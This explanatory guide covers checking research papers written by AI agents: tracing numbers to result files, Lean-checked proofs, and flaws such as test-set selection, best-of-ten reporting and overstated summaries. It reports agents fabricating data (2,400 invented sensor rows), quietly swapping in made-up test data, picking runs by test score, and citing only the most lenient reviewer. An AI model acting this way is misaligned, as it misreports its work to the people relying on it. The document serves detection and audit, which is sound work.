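An invented number could easily be labelled "wrong source" in this count, and the last row may be an example. An agent is unlikely to have copied a running time into a sentence about multipliers. It may have calculated 1.57 without saving it, or made it up, and the match may be a coincidence. Such coincidences are common in large result files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of claimed numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers also appeared somewhere in the files.

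Most of the 47 are probably still genuine misattributions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention only a few unrelated matches, and an older method's four-digit result is unlikely to appear under the new method's name by chance. But they do not count the cases of each fault, so the share of unsupported numbers that are misattributed (89% in the sample, 81% after weighting to represent all claims) may be somewhat too high. Some of the six numbers missing from the files came from earlier papers, and the agents seem to have worked out others while writing, so the six are not clearly inventions either.

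### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a reported number with the words around its possible sources. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict for the same input.

The program first collects claims from the paper's LaTeX source, the text file that produces the PDF. A claim is any number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. Its context is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. The program ignores whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it misses some important errors. For example, the benchmark's LLM judge found papers that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeated runs when there were nine.

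The program then lists every number in the result files and logs, with its column header, log line or stored name. It excludes the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in an agent's notes is not evidence that a run produced it. A claim matches an entry if

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

Here v is the reported number, d is its number of decimal places and u is the number in the file. The factor λ is 1, but for percentages the program also tries 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. A reported 0.8749 matches any value from 0.87485 to 0.87495.

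Next, the program scores how well each matching entry fits the claim:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words around the claim, and E is the set of words in the entry's name, line and file path. |C ∩ E| counts the words they share, |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words across both sets, and |C| counts the words in C. Suppose a sentence has eight meaningful words, an entry has four, and they share three. That makes nine distinct words, so the score is 3/(3 × 2.83), or about 0.35. With only one shared word, it would be 0.11. The program keeps the best score, S, and requires it to be at least 0.12. It skips entries from bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, because a paper's summary figures rarely come from there.

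A good score can still be luck. In a file with hundreds of similar results, almost any nearby number would have an entry with the right words. The program therefore repeats the scoring with decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number:

v_k = v + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8, ±10

For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If n of the ten decoys score at least as high as the real number, then

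p = (1 + n)/11

The program certifies a claim only if p is at most 0.1. The real number has to beat all ten decoys, because one successful decoy would make p 2/11, or about 0.18.

In one paper, an agent wrote that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The number matches two entries, the better of which is 0.87487, stored as "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the claim. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result of an encoder that compresses sensor data. This number matches 24 entries, but the best match is a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the program does not certify the claim. The human labels match both verdicts.

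### What a certificate is worth

The program certified 85 of the 211 claims, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had kept aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. Most of the improvement on real claims came from the context score, which raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoys helped with numbers constructed to be wrong, cutting the share certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

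The program trades recall for this high precision, certifying only about a third of traceable claims. Most of the claims it leaves uncertified are traceable (57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample). One common reason is that a sentence contains several numbers, and the extra words push its score just below the threshold. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of misconduct.

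Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the paper's context and the three best-matching entries for each claim. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. They suggest accepting what the program certifies and using a language model to sort the rest for human review. Their own figures favour running both on every claim. The table covers the 129 claims that played no part in tuning, with counts worked out from the published totals:

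| Program | Language model | Claims | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | Accepts | 52 | 51 |
| Certifies | Rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Does not certify | Accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Does not certify | Rejects | 22 | 3 |

All five certified claims that the language model rejected were unsupported. Five cases are too few for a firm rule, but a person can check such disagreements with little effort. A reader could accept the claims that pass both checks, examine those the language model rejects, and check a sample of the rest, of which about one in five is unsupported.

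The program's results are less useful for comparing agents. It certified on average 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. Differences in how traceable the numbers are cannot fully explain this gap, though Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute it to them because the program's recall looked the same across agents in the labelled sample. To certify 76% of an agent's numbers at 92% precision, the program must recognise at least 70% of the traceable ones, about twice its average recall. OpenAI's agents probably also store results under names that resemble the wording of their papers.

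The human labels also have limits. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims that both labelled, but when the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, only 75% got the same label again. The program also needs LaTeX and readable result files, and some of the largest submissions exceeded its time or storage limits.

Even a correct certificate shows only that a result file supports the number. The agent that made up 2,400 rows of sensor readings could have passed if it had saved its analysis, because its averages would have come from a real calculation on invented data.

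### What to require before the work starts

Nobody can recover a failed run or a random seed (the starting value for a program's random choices) that the agent did not save, so the user has to ask the agent in the original assignment to save these records.

| Record to require | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| A dated list of planned runs | Whether any planned run never started |
| The original data with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does | Whether the agent altered or replaced the data |
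| The code version, settings and random seed for each run | Whether the paper describes what ran, and whether a repeat gives the same result |
| A log of every run, including failures, in storage that the agent cannot edit | Whether the run took place, and whether the agent reported only the best of many |
| Result files that name the model, dataset, metric and statistic in the paper's own terms | Whether 0.045 is an average error or a standard deviation |
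| A script that copies numbers from the result files into the paper | Which entry each number came from |
| A saved calculation for any number worked out during writing | Where the ratios and percentages came from |

The complete set of logs matters because a number can be traceable and still mislead. In an Epoch AI study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Every submitted number came from a real run, but the agents disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all.

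For a small job, the named result files and the script are the best place to start because they address the most common fault in the labelled sample. The script can still pick the wrong entry, but a reader can inspect the line of code that picked it.

### Checks that need only the paper

Two older tests can be used when there are no files. Statcheck, a program for psychology papers, recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. If a paper reports t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value should be about 0.036, so a printed value of 0.01 is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that when Statcheck's developers tried it on some 250,000 p-values, about half the papers had at least one that did not match its test statistic.

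The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible for the sample size. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. An average of 3.45 or 3.50 is possible, but 3.47 is not. With more than 100 people, the possible averages are so close together that the test can't rule out any figure with two decimals.

Both tests take seconds and can expose a badly invented number. They are much worse at catching misattribution, because a real result from the wrong run is usually a possible value. They also apply mainly to survey-type data and standard significance tests, which many computational papers lack.

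### What a machine-checked proof settles

A mathematical proof has no run behind it, so it can't be checked against a log. Mathematicians normally check each other's proofs by reading them, but OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gave them far more than they could read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, after an unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

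The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and that the company revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

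In Lean, someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already proved. The kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. But *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that a successful check establishes only the statement in the code, relative to those definitions, imported results and axioms.

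A reader should make sure that the proof is complete before relying on the check. An author can add an axiom that assumes what is hard to prove, or write "sorry", a command that makes Lean accept a missing proof. Searching the text for "sorry" is not enough, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list reveals any "sorry" in the results the theorem builds on. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rebuilds each proof that users submit in a fresh environment without network access and allows only three standard axioms.

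This kind of checking can also help outside pure mathematics. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. In three papers with known errors, the system found each error at the step identified in the published correction. It takes hours per paper, and its developers have tested it on only seven papers, which is too few to estimate an error rate. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statements match the paper.

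### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

The kernel can't check whether a definition matches what the mathematician meant. If a project's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Under the real definition, this is a famous unsolved problem.

OpenAI's October release has a less extreme case. The manuscript HyperbolicObstruction requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, but the Lean version leaves out this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, and Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point it out in *LeanReviewBench*. Dropping an assumption makes the formal theorem more general, but dropping a condition on something the theorem is meant to construct leaves part of the result unproved.

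Mismatches are common even when people write the statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed Lean versions of 50 published theorems. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the Lean versions and missing assumptions in seven of the original papers. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of such mismatches by early October 2026.

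AI audits help, but they are not reliable enough to use alone. Qiu and colleagues asked six models to judge whether 197 statements from 18 Lean projects matched their sources; 110 did not. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly. This figure needs some caution because GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of the answer key, a person reviewed only the cases Astra was unsure about, and the two OpenAI models may make some of the same mistakes.

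Comparing statements is much less work than reading proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean code for ten earlier results that OpenAI had released in August. The theorem statements and their definitions make up 0.263% of it, about 57 kilobytes compared with 21.6 megabytes of proofs. But the 38 statements depend on 218 definitions written for the project, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had done so.

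OpenFrontiers has a sensible procedure for checking its own benchmark statements. One AI reviewer compares the formal statement with the source clause by clause, and another looks for an easy way to prove or refute the formal statement. If a supposedly difficult theorem has a three-line proof, the formal statement is probably wrong. A specialist can then concentrate on the definitions and on any clause the reviewers disagree about.

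### Whether the written proof is the one Lean checked

A correct Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is correct, because the model may have repaired or replaced the argument while translating it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

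Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One written lemma bounds a solution using four more derivatives of the input than it controls in the output. The closest Lean lemma needs five more, so it is weaker. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem.

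They also prove that no computer program can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but mathematicians can still compare a single lemma with its Lean version. A reader who needs only the final theorem can accept a different but valid Lean proof, while one who wants to use an intermediate lemma has to check that the Lean proof includes that lemma.

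Errors in the written versions may be widespread. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven preprints contained prominent results and may not represent the rest of the release.

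Some manuscripts are also too hard to follow to be checked by reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The Lean code may be no easier to follow. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) analysed 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

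### Whether the result is new

A proof can pass the proof checker Lean even if the theorem was already proved in 1950. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

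A result can also be new but owe more to earlier work than its authors admit. When OpenAI announced the August results, it said that nobody had made progress on the main result in these problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. All ten results had Lean proofs, but a Lean proof doesn't show whether earlier work was properly cited.

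Checking for novelty means searching the literature for the theorem under other names and for the main steps of the proof, preferably with a specialist's help. This is slow for a large release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his area and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 groups for new lemmas and methods, and describes the judgements of novelty as provisional.

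## Judging whether a finding is overstated

A paper's conclusion can be too strong even when every number comes from a real run. The experiment may have favoured the method it was meant to test, the summary may claim more than the results show, or somebody else may have made the discovery first. Checking for these problems takes more judgement than looking up a reference, but a reader can settle many cases with simple questions about the number of runs, the test data and the wording.

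### Four faults in method

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts: training data, from which the method learns; validation data, used to choose between versions; and test data, kept aside for one final measurement. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested AI scientist systems for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, letting the method learn from the test data (data leakage), reporting only flattering measures, and running many experiments but reporting the one with the best test score.

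Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task because any public benchmark may have been in a model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because they wrote the rules, they knew how hard each dataset was and the best score a method could legitimately get.

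To test benchmark choice, researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, labeled with random five-letter names, and asked for four. They ran each system 1,000 times with a supposed best score to date beside each name, higher for the easier datasets, and 1,000 times without the scores. Only about a third of the plans from The AI Scientist v2 named a dataset. Its choices were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty without the scores, but the share at the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1% when the scores were shown. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty. When it chose datasets, it took the first four on the list about 80% of the time, with or without the scores.

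Both systems chose their datasets before running any experiments, so they were not picking ones on which their own methods had done well. A preference for datasets with high published scores can still make a paper look stronger than it should. A reader can ask why the paper uses these datasets and which standard ones are missing.

To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method that has learned the rule perfectly will then agree with only 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a score well above that means something is wrong. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 had trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four runs, because it had replaced the supplied data with its own or used only part of them. A perfect score is practically impossible on even 50 examples if a fifth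 of the labels are wrong, so at least some of those runs must have used made-up data. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and synthetic data in another, and its papers mentioned neither. The easiest check is to compare the number of test examples in the log with the official size of the dataset.

The test of measures used two new versions of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy is

SWA = Σ(cᵢ × rᵢ) / Σcᵢ

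where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in example i, and rᵢ is 1 if the method classifies it correctly and 0 if not. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The researchers then mislabelled some of the test examples with the most shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or some of those with the most colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. A system looking for a flattering result would report only the measure with less damage.

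Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When they listed shape-weighted accuracy first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether this made its results look better or worse. When they listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it left out the less flattering one, but with so few cases this could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used substitutes such as F1 or training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. Readers can catch missing or substituted measures by comparing those in the paper with those in the assignment.

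The clearest fault was selecting experiments after seeing their test scores. Both systems have a component that scores finished experiments and decides which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, with the same ranking on training, validation and test data. They made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so that the best experiment on the training and validation data had the worst test score. A component that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

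| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

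Test scores influenced Agent Laboratory's choices and largely determined those of The AI Scientist v2. Once a system chooses by test score, that score is no longer an independent measurement. The experiment does not show how much this inflated the results in finished papers. Developers could prevent the inflation by hiding the test scores until the system has made its final choice.

### Finding these faults from the outside

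Luo and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could detect the faults. For each fault, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 projects, half of them faulty. They provided only the paper in one condition and added the logs and code in the other. The figures come from the September 2025 version of the study.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faulty projects found, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
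|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper to go on, this judge did about as well as guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. A paper that reports one experiment looks the same whether the system ran one or fifty. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code for any research an AI scientist did by itself.

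The results with logs are less impressive than they look. The judge's instructions described the fault to look for, and the researchers had planted examples of leakage and misused measures by hand, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. The judge also flagged three in ten sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the judge's flags for that fault would be right. The paper also overstates its statistics by giving a p-value below 10⁻⁷ for every fault. Its accuracies for benchmark choice amount to 115 and 145 correct verdicts out of 200, for which the p-value is about 0.002, though that is still convincing evidence of an improvement.

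### What the best of ten runs is worth

More recent agents also select their best results. In the Epoch AI study mentioned earlier, David Owen's InnovationEval (October 2026), agents submitted the best of many runs for each dataset. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the transcripts showed the agents were aware of this, and that little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection the task did not allow.

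The effect is easy to calculate. Identical runs give different results because training starts from random values. Suppose the results follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one point. If Φ(x) is the chance that one run lands less than x points above the average, then for the best of n independent runs

P(best < x) = Φ(x)ⁿ

With ten runs, this probability is one half when Φ(x) is 0.933, at x = 1.5. So half the time, the best of ten identical runs beats the average by more than 1.5 points even though nothing has improved. The mean advantage is 1.54 points.

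| Identical runs | Mean advantage of the best one | Chance that it beats the average by a point or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 97% |

The advantage grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so if that is three points, the best of ten runs gains about 4.6 points. Going from ten runs to twenty adds only a third of a standard deviation, so a rough count of the runs is enough for a useful estimate.

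Choosing the best run separately for each dataset, as the agents in InnovationEval did, inflates results more than choosing one run for all of them. With five datasets and ten runs, an agent that picks the best result on each dataset inflates every score, and therefore the average, by 1.54 points. If it had to pick one run by its average over all five, the random variation would partly cancel. The average would vary by only 1/√5, or 0.45 points, so the best of ten would be inflated by about 0.69 points.

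Trying several versions is legitimate if researchers don't use the final test to choose between them. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents made eight attempts at each task, and the researchers picked one by its score on development cases. On hidden cases, the chosen attempt scored 6.4 points higher than a random one. This gain is real because the attempts were different pieces of work and the hidden cases played no part in the choice. Picking by hidden score would have about doubled the gain, but nobody could do that in actual use.

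Disclosure also helps readers judge a score. *InnoGym* (2025), which measures how innovative agents are, discloses that it reports the best of three runs, so a reader can discount each score by about 0.85 standard deviations. Comparing its agents still needs some care, because the benchmark counts only runs that produced a valid submission, and an agent with one valid run had fewer chances at a high score than an agent with three. Agents with erratic results also gain more from taking the best run than consistent ones do.

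Showing that one method is really better than another takes more runs than most papers report. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation. If both are one point, that is 16 runs per method, and for a difference of half a point it is 64. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise concludes that a few attempts are enough to select a good piece of work but that ranking different set-ups takes tens of runs. It also tested the agents' work on data from a later year than they had used for tuning, and found that the tuning year had overstated the gains.

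If a paper reports only one run, the reader can't calculate a standard deviation. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes agents that worked on four machine learning ideas, three of which failed. The agents relied on experiments with one random seed and sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. When each method is run only once, a gain of one or two points may be just noise, so the first thing to ask for is a repeat.

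### Summaries that go beyond the study

A summary can overstate the result of a well-run experiment. Suppose 120 adults with mild depression used an app for eight weeks and their symptoms improved more than those of a control group. "The app reduces depression" leaves out who took part and for how long, and presents a past result as a general truth. "Patients with depression should use the app" goes further. It is advice that the trial did not test, because the trial included no one with severe depression and did not compare the app with other treatments.

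Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if its conclusions were broader than the original's. Most of the models overgeneralised even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

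Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by people and describe the models' as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. This is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare. If 10% of the human summaries were too broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 35% of the models' summaries were, which is 3.5 times the human rate. If 30% of the human summaries were too broad, the models' rate would be 68%, a little more than twice as high. The models were clearly worse than people, but "nearly five times" probably overstates the difference.

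Later writers can broaden a finding further. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites this study as showing that model summaries overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, but omits that the range applies to only three of the ten models. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), the summary of a talk on the experiments with coloured shapes, states that the systems "peek at test data during training" and pick easier benchmarks. In the September paper, neither system peeked and only one preferred easy benchmarks. The researchers later revised the paper, so the talk may reflect newer results, but someone who read only the summary would not learn what the September paper found.

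Agents can be just as selective about opinions of their own work. Kirgis and colleagues identified several failures in their two agents, including poor judgement about what makes research publishable. According to the trade publication R&D World, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their automated reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The agent's own review of one paper never recommended acceptance in ten rounds. Quoting the most favourable of several reviews is selection after the fact, and a reader can deal with it the same way, by asking how many reviews there were.

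A reader can test a conclusion by rewriting it to include who or what the researchers tested, the comparison they made, the size and uncertainty of the effect, and the period studied. If the new version sounds much less impressive, the original was probably overstated. A causal claim also needs a study design that can show causation, such as random assignment.

### Explanations that the data contradict

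An agent can also report a real effect but explain it wrongly. The position paper *Correct answer, wrong mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) argues that AI scientists defend general claims that their own data contradict. For example, an agent might find that discarding 10% of the training examples improves a model, and explain that those examples were mislabelled. If its ablations show that discarding a random 10% produces the same improvement, the improvement is real but the explanation is wrong. Kimi made a similar mistake in the flame-speed experiment when it interpreted a suspicious jump as two combustion regimes.

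The explanation matters because it tells people where else the result should hold. Someone who believed the explanation about mislabelled examples would expect no benefit on a clean dataset and a large benefit on a messy one, and might be wrong about both. The best test is to find a result that the explanation predicts and a rival explanation does not, then look for it in the agent's files, which often already include the relevant ablation. If nobody has run that ablation, the paper should call the explanation a hypothesis.

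### Evidence that never reached the literature

A literature review by an agent can summarise every paper correctly and still overstate the evidence, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. An agent that searched only the early literature would find the original claim, many supportive experiments and favourable review articles. A large replication across many laboratories in 2016 found little support for the effect. If the agent misses that replication, it may recommend a research programme based on an effect that probably doesn't exist.

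Chauhan measures the distortion as

Δ = P(the literature presents a hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

where both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. In psychology, about 36% of 100 studies replicated in a well-known project. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, Δ is 0.56. This is a rough estimate, since a true effect can fail to replicate in a small study, and the 100 studies do not represent all of psychology.

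The further claim that AI scientists amplify the gap is much weaker. Chauhan assigns multipliers of 1.4 to retrieval, 1.3 to writing and 1.2 to automated evaluation, which give a product of 2.18. A more cautious 1.1 for each step gives 1.33, which Chauhan offers as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But both calculations assume amplification, because nobody has measured the multipliers in a working system. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product can never show a reduction, although an agent instructed to look for failed replications might reduce the distortion.

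The practical advice is sounder than the index. Anyone searching for evidence that supports a finding should also search the topic with terms such as "replication", "null result" and "retraction", and check trial registries, which list studies including unpublished ones.

### Claims to be first

Novelty is the hardest part of a conclusion to verify, because it depends on everything other people have done. The claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems was wrong because the solutions were already in the literature. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had promoted the results, conceded this but argued that finding the solutions was still valuable because the mathematical literature is so hard to search.

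He had good evidence for a smaller claim, that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems a website listed as open. That would have shown it was a useful search tool. The announcement was wrong because it treated the lack of a known solution on one list as evidence that no solution existed. Someone who searches for a solution and doesn't find one should claim only that the search found none.

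The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery is harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported the company's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Anthropic's statement could still be accurate, because "helped discover" does not claim that the model worked alone, and a system that a laboratory has studied for years can still be new to the published literature. But if the group's findings were in the model's input, the central idea may have come from the group, in which case the announcement gave the model too much credit.

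A literature search could not decide between these accounts, because it would not find unpublished work. The dated conversations with Claude and the group's own records could together show what each side knew and when. If the main finding is in the conversations before it appears in the model's output, the model's contribution is what it added afterwards. The same question applies to any agent that receives a researcher's notes or drafts. A user who wants to credit an idea to the agent should keep the complete input and first check whether the idea was already there.

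### Working through a claim

Suppose an agent reports that its new forecasting method "significantly outperforms" the standard one, with 81.6% accuracy compared with 80.0%, and is "the first" to use a certain technique.

The reader starts by counting the runs in the log, which shows ten of the new method, with a standard deviation of one point, and one of the standard method. The agent reported a gain of 1.6 points using the best of its ten runs. The best of ten would score about 1.5 points above their average by chance, which leaves a gain of about 0.1 points.

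If the agent chose a run by its score on the test set, that score can't confirm the choice. The agent should run both methods again with new random seeds, on held-out data that had no part in the selection, and report the averages. The reader should also confirm that the agent used the full test set. With 16 runs per method, a true difference of one point would probably show up. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,600 runs per method, but few readers would need to know about a difference that small.

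If the averages are close, the claim becomes "On one dataset, 16 runs of each method showed no clear difference in accuracy". Those runs could not establish the stronger claim that the methods are equally good.

The reader searches for prior work last, because the rewritten claim determines what still needs searching, which here is only the technique. The reader tries other names for it and looks in neighbouring fields and in the papers that the closest matches cite. If nothing turns up, the paper can report that the search found no earlier use, and give the databases and the date.

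## How much human and AI reviewers catch

A reader who has checked a paper alone can ask another person or a model to look for remaining errors. This helps if the second reviewer finds errors the first missed without raising too many false alarms. To measure recall, researchers plant known errors in papers and count how many a reviewer finds. Many tests leave out precision, which takes more work to measure because someone who understands the paper has to judge every objection.

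### AI reviewers that see only the paper

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured the precision and recall of their AI checker in *To Err Is Human*. The checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, then to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published AI papers and checked by hand 316 of its objections, from 60 of those papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 300,000. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

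The checker raised an average of 4.7 objections per paper. If both rates held everywhere, about 3.9 of these would be correct and an average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. These estimates are rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones and the researchers were judging their own tool. The researchers considered most of the 263 mistakes minor and 86 potentially substantive. The checker had labelled only 62 of those 86 potentially substantive, so a reader who looked only at objections with that label would miss the other 24.

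Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *FLAWS*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 write errors that undermine a main claim of a machine learning paper, and discarded any that the same model could find again. Five models then searched for the remaining 713 errors, listing up to ten suspicious passages per paper with the most serious first. GPT 5 did best, but it found 39.1% of the errors, and its first choice was right 9.0% of the time.

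More recent models have done better on other material. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he also deleted important information, such as how the authors had calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, while Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 30. Litvak reports that the best system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covers eight subject areas, found 71.6%.

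| Test | Best system | Recall | Objections per paper | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 with a second pass | 60% | 5.3 in the 60 checked papers | 83% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT 5 | 39% | 8.5 | Not measured |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 51 | Not measured |

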